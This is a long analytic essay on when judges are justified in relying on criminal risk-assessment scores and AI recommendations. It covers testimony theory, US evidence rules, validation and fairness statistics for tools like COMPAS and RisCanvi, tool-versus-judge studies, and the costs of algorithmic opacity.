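Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), argues that both sides of this debate misdescribe what a speaker offers. Someone who tells me that the bridge is closed takes responsibility for its being true, and that assurance is my reason to believe her. Tire tracks turning back before the bridge would give me only evidence. Moran points out that we usually distrust evidence that someone has produced to make us believe something, yet we accept statements made for that purpose. He thinks we accept them because the speaker has openly taken responsibility for them.

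Jennifer Lackey objects that taking responsibility for a claim doesn't make it more likely to be true. A sincere speaker who is nearly always wrong can assure her listeners of a claim without giving them good reason to believe it. An eavesdropper can learn as much from a reliable speaker as the intended listener can, even though nobody has assured him of anything.

Moran's view requires the judge to find someone who will vouch for the claim that an 8 means a high risk of rearrest. Sparrow and Flenady similarly demand that a person vouch for a machine's output, and both views have the same problem, which is that each person involved can answer for only part of the score. A county could partly remedy this by having a named official certify every year that the tool still predicts rearrest locally. But Moran's view also faces the eavesdropper objection, since a judge who comes across a validation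 study written for probation managers has as good a reason to believe its figures as they do.

### Contributions from both sides

In *Learning from Words* (2008), Lackey concludes that speaker and hearer must each contribute. The speaker's statement must be reliable, and the hearer must have positive reasons for accepting it and no undefeated defeaters. To show that positive reasons are necessary, she imagines a man who finds a diary dropped by an alien and written in what appears to be English. He has no evidence that aliens write falsehoods in their diaries, but he also has no idea whether they use the words as we do or keep diaries to record facts. Believing the diary would be irrational even if every word were true. A judge who receives a score from an unfamiliar tool without an explanation of the scale is in a similar position.

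The speaker's part is necessary because a hearer can have excellent reasons for believing an unreliable source. Suppose our judge has read a sound local study of the tool, but the company has since changed the weights without telling anyone. She has done everything we could ask of her, but the score of 8 is still a poor basis for belief.

A judge can't see whether half of Lackey's requirement is met, so she can't use it to decide what to do. It is more useful to the people who supply the score, since it makes them responsible for ensuring that the tool the judge uses is the one she has reasons to believe in. Critics also object that small children learn from testimony before they can have positive reasons for accepting it, but this matters little for judges.

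Lackey also holds that the statement has to be reliable, not the speaker's belief. In her best-known example, a teacher who privately rejects evolution teaches it accurately, and her pupils gain knowledge that she doesn't have. Her account is therefore easier to extend to a tool, which has no beliefs.

### Choosing between experts

Suppose a defense psychologist testifies that the man with the 8 is a low risk. The judge is now a novice who has to choose between experts who disagree on a question he can't settle himself. Alvin Goldman discusses this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) and describes five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other third-party appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

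Arguments help a novice even when he can't follow them fully, because he can notice that one expert answers objections and the other doesn't. The psychologist can explain her opinion and respond to questions, but the tool can't, so the judge will hear arguments for the score only if someone comes to court to defend it. That person also has to know how the tool works, which is difficult when the formula is secret.

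Agreement is easy to overestimate. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds nothing to his authority. If the probation officer, the prosecutor and a treatment provider all call the man high risk because they have read the same risk score of 8, the judge still has only one independent opinion. A second tool that uses the same arrest records is not fully independent either. Courtroom procedure can also hide agreement. Slobogin describes the "99:1 problem", in which a hearing with one expert on each side gives a maverick the same exposure as someone whose views nearly all of the field shares.

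For a tool, the equivalent of a credential is approval by an independent body. Slobogin would have a legislative, executive or appellate body vet each assessment technique for the whole jurisdiction, with help from a party independent of the developer, preferably a university. Judges would then not have to repeat the inquiry in every case, and poor defendants would not need to hire a statistician. Even established software may not have been independently tested. In *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, Roth (2024) cites a computer scientist's finding that no financially independent body had tested STRMix, one of the two main programs for interpreting DNA mixtures in the United States.

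A judge can often find out who has a financial interest in a tool by asking who sells it and who paid for the studies of it. A financial interest makes the developer's own studies less persuasive, though it doesn't show that the tool is wrong.

Track records are the most valuable of the five. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the predicted eclipse happens. Anyone can count arrests in the same way, but one case shows almost nothing, since many people with a score of 8 will not be rearrested even if the tool is accurate. The judge needs a study of a large group. Her own experience is no substitute, because she generally sees people again only if they are rearrested.

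### What evidence law requires

American evidence law makes similar demands of human experts. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, expert testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told trial judges to consider testing, error rates, peer review and acceptance in the field. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony meets these standards. Experts are therefore not entitled by default to be heard as experts, and in that respect the rule is reductionist.

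Slobogin applies these rules to testimony about risk and arrives at four requirements:

- The testimony must be material, meaning that it bears on the legal question. It should concern the right outcome, over the right period, and draw on people similar to the defendant.
- It must be probative, or accurate enough to make a difference. A technique should separate higher-risk from lower-risk people, attach roughly correct percentages to them, stay up to date, and give consistent results for similar people. The evaluator must also have applied it properly in the case at hand.
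- It must be helpful, telling the judge something she could not have worked out for herself.
- It must not be prejudicial, which here means that its presentation shouldn't encourage misuse.

Many existing tools have trouble meeting the first requirement. Some laws require a risk of serious violence, but the COMPAS definition of a violent offense includes misdemeanor assault. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, another widely used tool, estimates risk over seven or ten years. Federal law normally requires a trial within about 100 days of arrest, so a judge deciding on pretrial detention learns little from a seven-year figure. Slobogin notes that the *Loomis* court recognized the importance of testing a tool on similar people but didn't require such testing.

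Under the second requirement, an outside body would assess the technique, and the judge would check only whether the evaluator scored this defendant correctly. This division is useful because judges and lawyers are much better at finding a conviction that belongs to someone else than at assessing a validation study. To satisfy the fourth requirement, Slobogin would bar experts from calling a defendant "high risk" unless research ties the phrase to a probability or some other identifiable standard. Instead of an 8, our judge would read that the man shares certain traits with a group, and that a stated percentage range of that group, perhaps 45 to 55 percent, commit a given type of offense within a given period if they receive no supervision.

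These rules have little effect where judges most often see risk scores. Slobogin notes that admissibility rules don't apply at federal pretrial detention hearings, and that a federal appeals court has held *Daubert* inapplicable at sentencing. The usual justification is that judges, unlike jurors, can discount weak evidence. But he cites research in which judges understood peer review well and had more trouble with error rates. He also points out that *Daubert* was a suit for damages, and it is hard to see why a court should demand better evidence before awarding money than before imprisoning someone.

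Another gap, Roth explains, is that *Daubert* applies only to human experts, so a party who offers a machine's output without an expert has to show only that it is relevant and authentic. Cross-examining a programmer doesn't make up for this, because the programmer can describe the software in broad terms but did not personally produce the result. In Roth's example, a software expert found 19,500 errors in the code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-alcohol machine, and believed that nine of them could affect a reading. A court admitted the reading anyway, partly because the expert couldn't say with reasonable certainty that the errors had caused a false result in that case. In effect, the court granted a default entitlement to rely on the machine and made it very hard to defeat. Roth would rely more on testing before use, which suits software because the same program runs in case after case.

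The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has tried to close the gap with a new Rule 707. Its report gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a face recognition system and has no idea how it works. The draft the committee published for comment in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the draft exempted simple instruments such as thermometers and scales, but critics still feared that it would cover location data and surveillance footage.

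In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. The party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. In its draft note, the committee asks whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. Goldman's novice would ask similar questions about an expert's record and interests.

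The committee did not send the redraft out for another round of comment, and the rule's prospects have since worsened. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), from the law firm Baker Botts, reports that experts invited to an October meeting struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software. In November, Overley wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) that officials were moving toward shelving the project. Even if the rule took effect, it would not cover a score in a presentence report, because it would apply to evidence at trial.

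*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) presents a forthcoming article in which Jeffrey Bellin argues that the existing rules mostly work, but that none squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. He proposes using hearsay law, which restricts the use of statements made outside court. The committee thinks that hearsay law probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Whether an output is testimony therefore matters in practice. If it isn't, it falls outside the rules designed for absent speakers, and courts need another way to exclude unreliable output.

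### When there is no correct answer to check

All of these tests work best when someone can compare outputs with facts, which is sometimes impossible. Roth notes that DNA software can have a low rate of false matches and still be off by a factor of ten in the likelihood ratio it reports for the strength of a match. There is no true ratio to compare it with. Risk scores are easier to test. But if a language model advises a judge to choose prison over probation, no later event will show that the advice was right. Even a new arrest would only show that the defendant reoffended, which is one of several considerations in choosing a sentence.

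Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing how well a recommendation holds up when the question changes. They run four kinds of test in order and classify the recommendation by the first one it fails. Applied to the advice against probation, the tests might look like this:

| Test | Example | Result if the advice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same question | Ask again several times | No warrant |
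| Reword it without changing the decision | List probation before prison | No warrant |
| Make the case more specific | Add that the man has just found a job | Conditional warrant |
| Broaden or shift the case | Ask about a similar offense | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that passes all four has strong warrant. Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on models from the OpenAI, Anthropic and Llama families, using 100 two-option questions and a separate set of 40 for which experts had assigned or confirmed the expected category. On those 40, the average category never fell as the expected category rose for any of the six models, and the upward trend was statistically significant for five. People also agreed with one another more on questions where the models' advice received a higher category.

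A judge has good reason to ignore the advice if the model fails the early tests, for example by recommending whichever of prison and probation is listed first. A failure on the third test can also be useful, because it shows which facts she needs to find out. If the advice changes when the model is told that the man has a job, she should ask whether he has one.

Passing the tests proves much less. A model that recommended prison in every case would pass all four and receive the highest category, although its advice would be worthless. Some details ought to change a recommendation, and a model whose recommendation never changes may not be using them. Agreement among people is also an imperfect check, because people can share a prejudice. The tests show whether advice is stable, and stability is necessary but not sufficient for relying on it. Somebody still has to examine the reasons for the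 recommendation and be prepared to defend them.

### What the theories have in common

Applied to a purchased tool, the four theories agree on several conditions for relying on a score:

- The judge knows what the score means, including the outcome, the period and the comparison group.
- The answers about this defendant are correct, as far as she can tell.
- Someone has good evidence that the tool predicts that outcome among similar people.
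- She has no unanswered reason to doubt the score, such as a warning that nobody has tested the tool locally.

The theories differ on who needs to have the evidence. Suppose a chief judge circulates a memo saying that the tool has passed a local validation study, and our judge reads nothing else. An anti-reductionist would say the memo is enough unless she has a reason to doubt it. Fricker would ask whether she has grounds for thinking the chief judge is competent to assess a statistical study; his competence is less certain than his honesty. Moran would say that she has his assurance and can hold him to it. Lackey would require her to have some reason to believe the memo, and would add that if the study was badly done, her belief in the score is unjustified, even if it was reasonable for her to trust her colleague.

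## How accurate are risk tools, alone and against human judges?

When a chief judge reports that a tool has passed a validation study, he usually means that researchers compared its scores with later arrests and obtained an acceptable AUC. On that measure, 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect the results of three earlier reviews:

| Tools | AUC |
|---|---|
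| Six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Nine sentencing tools, all studies | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| The same nine, studies of more than 500 people | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Nine tools in 68 studies from 13 countries (averages) | 0.66 for any offending, 0.72 for violent, 0.74 for sexual |

The most extreme accuracy figures for the sentencing tools, including one worse than chance, come from small studies. Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020) report in *Forks Over Knives* that most of the rest are around 0.70, which one published standard counts as adequate.

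Given one person who was rearrested and one who was not, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 scores the rearrested person higher seven times out of ten. But a judge has one defendant and wants to know how often people like him are rearrested, which the AUC alone doesn't tell her. Suppose, for illustration, that police rearrest 20 percent of the people a court releases, and that the scores of those they rearrest and those they don't form two bell curves of the same width. With an AUC of 0.70, police would rearrest about 39 percent of the highest-scoring fifth and about 7 percent of the lowest-scoring fifth. The judge could then conclude that a man in the highest-scoring fifth is about twice as likely as the average defendant to be rearrested, but not that he will be, since about six in ten people in that group are not.

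*Concerns over accuracy of tools to predict risk of repeat offending* (Medical Xpress, 2012) reported on a 2012 review in the *British Medical Journal*. The review concluded that risk tools seem to identify low-risk people very accurately, but that the evidence did not support using them alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release. Much of the success with low-risk people is due to the base rate. In the example above, "low risk" is right about 93 percent of the time for the lowest fifth, but would be right 80 percent of the time for people picked at random.

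Very few validation studies report calibration, so a judge often has no evidence that a tool's percentages are right, even with evidence that it ranks people correctly. This matters most when the outcome is rare. Greene and colleagues mention a pretrial tool whose study found that only 3.8 percent of people were arrested for a violent crime. A group with three times that risk would rank at the top, yet almost nine in ten of its members would not be arrested for a violent crime.

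A tool can also have a respectable accuracy rate while missing most of the people who return to prison. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to inform decisions about parole and prison conditions. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested it on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29 percent went back to prison on a new sentence within five years. RisCanvi classified 71.5 percent of them correctly. Predicting that nobody would return would have been right about 71 percent of the time, and RisCanvi came close to doing that, since it missed 84 percent of those who did return.

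### What the studies cannot observe

Most validation studies count rearrests or new convictions, not offenses. Many crimes are never reported, and police arrest some people who have done nothing. This gap matters more because police watch some neighborhoods much more closely than others. If two men commit the same offenses but only one lives where police patrol heavily, that man is more likely to acquire a record, and so a high score, and more likely to be arrested again. The tool will appear to have predicted his behavior correctly. A validation study can't detect this error, because it checks the scores against the same kind of arrest data that produced them.

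Convictions are a stricter measure, but Singh and Castillo point out that courts are sometimes so slow that a person serves one sentence, goes home, and then returns to prison for a crime committed before the first term. To separate these cases from real reoffending, they had to turn the legal rules into an algorithm and check its labels against those of specialists at the Catalan justice department. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which depend much less on how many police officers a city employs.

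A risk tool's measured performance also depends on the length of the follow-up. When researchers tested the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide over 3.5, 6 and 10 years, the share of people who committed a new violent offense rose from 15 to 31 to 43 percent, and several measures of the tool's performance changed with it.

A second limit is that nobody knows what detained people would have done if released. Researchers can assume they would have behaved like released people with the same score, but judges see things that the score leaves out. Suppose two men both score 4, and the judge detains the one who has threatened a witness. We can then infer little about him from the released man's good behavior. If judges often detain people for good reasons like this, the rearrest rate among released people who score 4 is lower than it would be if everyone with that score were released, though the two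 rates may be about the same if judges' reasons are bad.

A result from one place may not hold in another, or in the same place later. Greene and colleagues note that the PSA's developers used data from about 300 American jurisdictions, and that Kentucky, Arizona, New Jersey and Utah then adopted it statewide, although their defendants probably differ from that mix. Some agencies have also used a tool built for decisions about release from prison to make decisions about probation. In Singh and Castillo's data, 44 percent of people who left Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2014 returned within five years, compared with 29 percent of those who left in 2019. An estimate that was right for the earlier group would overstate the later group's risk by about half. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence is not solid enough to establish which tools predict best, or how well any of them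 would work outside the setting where researchers studied it.

### When tools disagree

In *State v. Gordon*, an Iowa case, the presentence report rated the defendant's risk of committing another sexual offense as high on one tool, SOTIPS, and average on another, STATIC-99R. Greene and colleagues use the case to introduce "predictive inconsistency," in which equally defensible choices by a tool's designers lead to different scores for the same person. These choices include whether to count arrests or convictions, how long to follow people, how to handle missing answers, which factors to keep and how many risk categories to have. A judge sees only the result of one set of choices.

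*Forks Over Knives* is a conceptual paper and does not measure how often tools disagree. Other researchers have measured something similar by building many models from the same data and comparing their predictions. Two equally accurate models can still disagree often if they are wrong about different people. If each is wrong about 25 of the same 100 people, they can disagree about up to 50 of them.

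*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measured how much predictions can differ between models of similar accuracy, using a well-known set of COMPAS records from Florida. In the worst case, a model only 1 percent less accurate than the best one changed the prediction for more than 17 percent of people. Across all the models within that margin, the prediction for 44 percent of people depended on which model was used.

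Singh and Castillo found less disagreement between models in Catalonia. They built 78 models that were similarly accurate but gave quite different weights to the same factors. Two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91 percent of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 percent of people. The two studies differ more in method than in results. Marx and colleagues searched for the models that disagreed most, while the 91 percent is an average over pairs. Singh and Castillo also included only models with similar error rates across groups and in which signs of rehabilitation could never raise a person's score. They think these restrictions may have made the models more alike.

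The disagreements in Catalonia were mostly about people close to the cutoff, so they matter less to a judge when a score is very high or very low. For someone near the cutoff, the label "high risk" may depend on which of several equally good models the county bought. A judge who knows this has a partial defeater. She still has reason to think the person's risk is somewhere in the middle, but no longer has much reason to prefer one label to the other. Most judges see a score from only one tool, so they don't find out when another would have disagreed.

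Two tools can give the same person different labels while making similar predictions. SOTIPS has three categories and STATIC-99R has five, so a "high" on one could mean about the same chance of reoffending as an "average" on the other. A judge in Gordon's case should ask what percentage chance each label represents, for what offense and over how many years. Tools may also measure different things. Public Safety Canada's *Combining Risk Assessment Tools* describes a scale of sexual offending on which people with high scores had low rates of violent and general reoffending. Averaging two tools' results is plausible if they measure the same characteristics, but otherwise the average can predict worse than either tool alone.

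When equally good models do disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest of their scores, on the old legal principle that doubt should favor the accused. On the 2019 releases, this rule had a higher balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for people who returned to prison and people who did not) than averaging the models or picking one at random. Part of its advantage comes from the training data, which contained too many failures because people released less than five years earlier couldn't yet count as successes. As a result, the models tended to overpredict returns to prison. The principle is reasonable for punitive decisions in any case, but elsewhere it might lead to more missed offenses.

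### Tools against people

A judge who sets aside an imperfect tool will use her own judgment, so the accuracy of that judgment matters. In a much-discussed 2018 experiment, Dressel and Farid paid 400 people online to read short descriptions of real defendants from the Florida records and predict whether each would commit another crime within two years. Each participant saw 50 defendants, described by age, sex, current charge and number of earlier adult and juvenile offenses. The participants were right 62 percent of the time, and COMPAS 65 percent. This made it hard to see why courts should buy a tool that untrained people could nearly match.

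Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the design had helped the strangers. After each answer, Dressel and Farid had told participants whether they were right. About half the defendants in the sample were rearrested, and the descriptions contained only a few facts, all of them relevant. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and four sets of records, and gave feedback to only some of them. On the original records they got nearly the original result. They then asked about violent rearrest, which happened to only 11 percent of defendants:

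| Who predicted | Any rearrest (48% base rate) | Violent rearrest (11% base rate) |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65% correct | 89% correct |
| People with feedback | 64% correct | 83% correct |
| People without feedback | 62% correct | 60% correct |

Feedback made so much difference because it taught people how rare violent rearrest was. The experimenters had repeatedly told everyone the base rate, but people without feedback still predicted far too many rearrests. People who were repeatedly told that they had wrongly predicted a rearrest learned to predict fewer. Judges seldom get this kind of feedback.

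The 89 percent is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence would have been just as accurate. A better test is how well people and tools rank defendants by risk. In one set of records, Lin and colleagues gave people without feedback ten additional facts about each defendant, such as employment and drinking. The half of the defendants they rated riskiest included 58 percent of those who later went back to prison, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. The half rated riskiest by the LSI-R, a widely used questionnaire-based tool, included 74 percent. The extra facts barely improved people's rankings, but they did improve those of a statistical model the researchers fitted to the same data.

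None of these participants was a judge. Real case files also contain more distractions than tidy descriptions do, which should make judges' predictions worse, but they sometimes include a useful fact that no questionnaire asks for. Comparing tools with judges requires data from real decisions, where a serious obstacle is that we can't observe how detained people would have behaved if released.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) solved much of this problem using bail decisions in New York City. Their method works because defendants there are assigned to judges more or less at random and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Both see the same mix of people. Researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved, so they can have an algorithm choose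 ten of them to detain and see how many of the other 80 missed court. If more of the strict judge's 80 missed court, the algorithm chose better than she did. No outcomes exist for defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, so Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about them.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 percent risk. When strict judges detained more people, they drew them from all levels of risk instead of choosing the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people arrested for minor offenses. In the simulations, following the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime.

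These figures are upper estimates, and they depend on several assumptions:

- "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court.
- The judges were trying to prevent only what the law told them to consider. A judge who released a low earner to save his job would appear to have made a mistake, although the gains survived some checks for motives of this kind.
- The detained defendants were not much more dangerous than their records suggest.
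- Every recommendation became a decision, which does not happen when judges are free to disagree.

Other evidence also suggests that the judges' inconsistency was a weakness. A model trained to imitate their decisions rather than predict behavior would have reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it copied their general policy without their lapses. In an earlier version of the paper, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) concluded that a key problem was judges' tendency to treat noise as signal, and they reported similar results in a national dataset.

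Ashesh Rambachan reanalyzed the New York data using weaker assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, he estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a minimum, so some of the other judges may make them too. Giving the algorithm only the decisions in which judges err systematically improved the results. Whether giving it all the decisions would be an improvement depended on how one weighs detention against misconduct.

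The algorithms that did well in New York were machine learning models that researchers built for the purpose, while courts mostly use simpler tools. When Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the PSA's recommendations on cash bail with the decisions of judges working without it, the PSA made more errors than the judges and, in particular, more often recommended harsher terms for people who would not have reoffended. Evidence that some algorithm can beat judges therefore gives a county reason to test its own tool against its own judges before relying on it.

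### Where to put the cutoff

Any cutoff for detention implies a rate of exchange between needless detentions and rearrests. Suppose a court considers one needless detention to be as bad as *k* rearrests that it could have prevented. Leaving aside the other costs of jail, it should detain a person with probability of rearrest *p* only if *p* is greater than *k*(1 − *p*), which means that

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

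If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 50 percent. If a needless detention is twice as bad as the other error, the cutoff rises to 67 percent. A court that detains everyone with a risk above 20 percent has set *k* at one quarter. It accepts up to four needless detentions to prevent one rearrest, perhaps without ever having discussed whether that is fair.

RisCanvi shows how little overall accuracy tells us about the balance between missed reoffenders and false alarms. For prisoners released in 2019, the tool in use and Singh and Castillo's lowest-score rule were almost equally accurate, at 71.5 and 71.2 percent. But the tool in use missed roughly 460 people who went back to prison and wrongly flagged about 70 who didn't, whereas the lowest-score rule missed about 170 and wrongly flagged about 370. The new models are also better at separating people who return to prison from those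 who don't, so the cutoff does not explain the whole difference. Still, the lowest-score rule is much riskier for prisoners who would never have reoffended, while the tool in use is riskier for future victims.

Judges rarely choose the cutoff. Greene and colleagues report that agencies often adjust the risk bands until the number of people in each suits their resources, because a tool that puts 90 percent of people in the high band doesn't help them decide whom to supervise closely. "High risk" may then mean only that a person is among those the county has enough officers to watch. That is a sensible way to assign officers, but a judge who treats the label as a reason for prison is using a cutoff set to fit an agency's resources.

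### Equal errors or equal meaning

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe replied that error rates cannot be expected to match across groups with different rearrest rates. Both sides had a point, since they used different standards of fairness. ProPublica compared error rates, meaning the share of people labeled high risk among those who were not rearrested and the share not labeled high risk among those who were. The other standard is predictive value, the share of people labeled high risk who are rearrested. If it is equal across groups, a high-risk label implies the same chance of rearrest in each group.

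An invented example shows why a tool normally can't satisfy both. Each group has 1,000 people, but police rearrest 500 in Group A and 200 in Group B. The last two columns show alternative ways of labeling Group B.

| | Group A | Group B, same error rates as A | Group B, same predictive value as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, labeled high risk | 300 of 500 | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Not rearrested, labeled high risk | 100 of 500 | 160 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
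| Share of rearrested people missed | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of others wrongly labeled | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Share of labeled people rearrested | 75% | 43% | 75% |

With equal error rates, "high risk" means a 75 percent chance of rearrest in Group A and a 43 percent chance in Group B, because Group B has more people who could be wrongly labeled and fewer who could be rightly labeled. To give the label the same meaning, the tool has to label fewer people in Group B, and then a member of Group A who would not have been rearrested is four times as likely to be wrongly labeled. If *b* is a group's base rate, *t* the share of rearrested people whom the tool labels high risk and *f* the share of the others, the predictive value is

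*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *b* is not, the results must differ unless the tool's labels are all correct or all wrong. Better data or a better model can reduce the errors, but can't remove the conflict without eliminating them.

A report that a tool is "equally accurate" across races should therefore specify the measure of accuracy. One review of 11 studies found that pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well for different racial and ethnic groups, though three studies reported worse predictions for defendants of color. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that the review's assessment was based on predictive value, and that comparing error rates might have led to a different conclusion. Which standard a court should use is a moral question, but the base rates in the argument are counts of arrests. If police arrest members of Group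 A more readily for the same conduct, some of its 500 rearrests reflect policing rather than behavior, and a label with the same predictive value in both groups would still exaggerate how much more dangerous Group A is.

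## Must a decision-maker understand how the score was produced?

Researchers have measured how well COMPAS predicts without seeing its formula, using only its scores and records of later arrests. If such evidence is enough to justify relying on a score, the secrecy that Eric Loomis complained about matters less than it seems to. But if a judge must also understand how the tool arrived at the score, hardly any judge is justified in relying on COMPAS, however well it predicts.

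### Three kinds of opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a computer process opaque to a person who doesn't know everything about it that is relevant to whether its result is justified. A process can therefore be opaque to a judge but clear to the engineer who wrote it. Davis and Purves distinguish the main causes of opacity in *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*. A company may keep its formula secret. The user may lack the training to understand it, like the Los Angeles police captain who said that his department's crime-prediction software "involves a mathematical equation I know nothing about". Or the model may be so complex that even the people who built it can't understand it.

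A legislature can order a company to disclose its formula, and a court can hire a statistician to explain one, but neither step makes a complex model simple enough to follow. Davis and Purves add that agencies often hide how they use a tool. Even a published formula wouldn't have shown how much the score counted in Loomis's sentence.

COMPAS is opaque mainly because its formula is a trade secret. Morin‑Martel (2023), in *Machine learning in bail decisions and judges' trustworthiness*, contrasts it with tools that are opaque because they are complex. Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that a statistician who saw the formula could understand it. Anyone who can add can follow how the PSA is scored, although it takes some training to understand why a pending charge adds three points to the score for a new arrest and a recent missed court date adds only one.

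A language model is too complex for anyone to follow. Its advice depends on billions of numbers set during training, and reading them would not help a judge understand why the model advised against probation. The algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues tested on New York bail cases is also hard to follow, because it averages many decision trees, each of which gives extra weight to the cases that the earlier trees predicted worst.

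### The case for relying on a tested tool

Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, argues that we can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without knowing how the algorithm produced it. This is a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it mostly produces true beliefs. Someone who sees a barn on a clear day is justified in believing it is a barn, even if they know nothing about how eyes work. Medicine often works the same way. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, summarize Alex John London's argument that doctors may prescribe a drug without knowing exactly how it works, because clinical studies have shown what it does for patients like theirs.

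Durán thinks a tool needs more than a high success rate to be reliable. He also asks whether it puts sound scientific concepts into practice and whether it has survived open debate and attempts to replicate its results. In 2016 two researchers claimed that a neural network could tell criminals from other people by their faces with about 95 percent accuracy. Durán denies that this made it reliable, because the accuracy came almost entirely from matching facial traits between two sets of photographs, and nothing in the network reflected what researchers know about the causes of crime. By the same standard, a risk score needs both a high AUC and a defense of treating rearrest as a measure of reoffending.

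Another argument is that transparency can't do what its supporters want. People often explain a complex model with a second, simpler program that estimates which factors mattered. Pozzi (2024), in *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, asks why we should believe the second program, which might itself be biased or leave out something important. A third program could explain the second, but it would raise the same question. At some point people must either examine a program directly or accept one without an explanation. This is a good objection to explaining complex models with other models, but it doesn't apply to the PSA, which people can examine directly.

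### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys gave up on full transparency for complex computations and looked to reliability instead. In a 2020 talk, however, he argued that counting successes is not enough, because a single gross error can show that a source lacks knowledge of its subject. Durán illustrates this with the rocket Ariane 5, which destroyed itself after its guidance software failed about 37 seconds into its flight. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, and the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large a number for the space set aside to store it. The software had worked on every earlier occasion, so one failure barely changed its success rate, but that failure showed it was unreliable for Ariane 5.

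The same problem arises when face recognition software identifies the wrong suspect. Suppose a program is wrong once in 10,000 searches. Investigators may reasonably keep using it if it confused a man with his twin. But if it matched him to a stranger who looks nothing like him, they should worry about what else it gets wrong, even though the error rate is the same.

Durán agrees that such errors are a real challenge to reliabilism, but denies that one of them always ends our justification for relying on a tool. He proposes four conditions for keeping, suspending or revising our confidence:

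- Run the program again under similar conditions. If the error doesn't recur, it may have been bad luck, such as a momentary fault in the computation. If it does, the fault is almost certainly systematic.
- Treat reliability as conditional. A face recognition program may fail when people wear surgical masks, so users should suspend their confidence in those conditions without abandoning the program for good.
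- Give up a ground for confidence when a better one defeats it. Anyone who believed in the criminal-face network because of its success rate should stop once they have a standard based on established theories of crime.
- Where nobody thought to check for a problem, let debate among the people who use and study the tool override its record.

Rerunning the program helps little with the formulas courts use, since the same answers always produce the same score. Conditional reliability is more useful, and explains why a county needs a local study. To show why debate matters, Durán describes NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. It wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because prescriptions for her pets appeared under her name. An overall accuracy figure would not have exposed this mistake. Finding it meant learning which prescriptions the program counted, which requires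 some transparency about its inputs. Durán accepts that his conditions probably don't cover every case.

Humphreys's objection is also stronger when applied to decisions than to beliefs. A court may reasonably believe that a program is nearly always right and still refuse to jail anyone on a match alone, because one person would bear all the harm of a rare error.

### What opacity costs a court

Davis and Purves object to opaque tools even when they are accurate and fair. In their view, a fully trustworthy court is competent, and its rules and incentives ensure that officials do what people depend on them to do. It also gives those people adequate reason to believe both. They compare such a court to a teacher who gives students feedback to show that she grades impartially. Without feedback, students can't tell whether a grade reflects her judgment or her mood. Similarly, a court that uses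 a secret tool may be treating everyone fairly but can't show a defendant that the tool isn't hiding discrimination.

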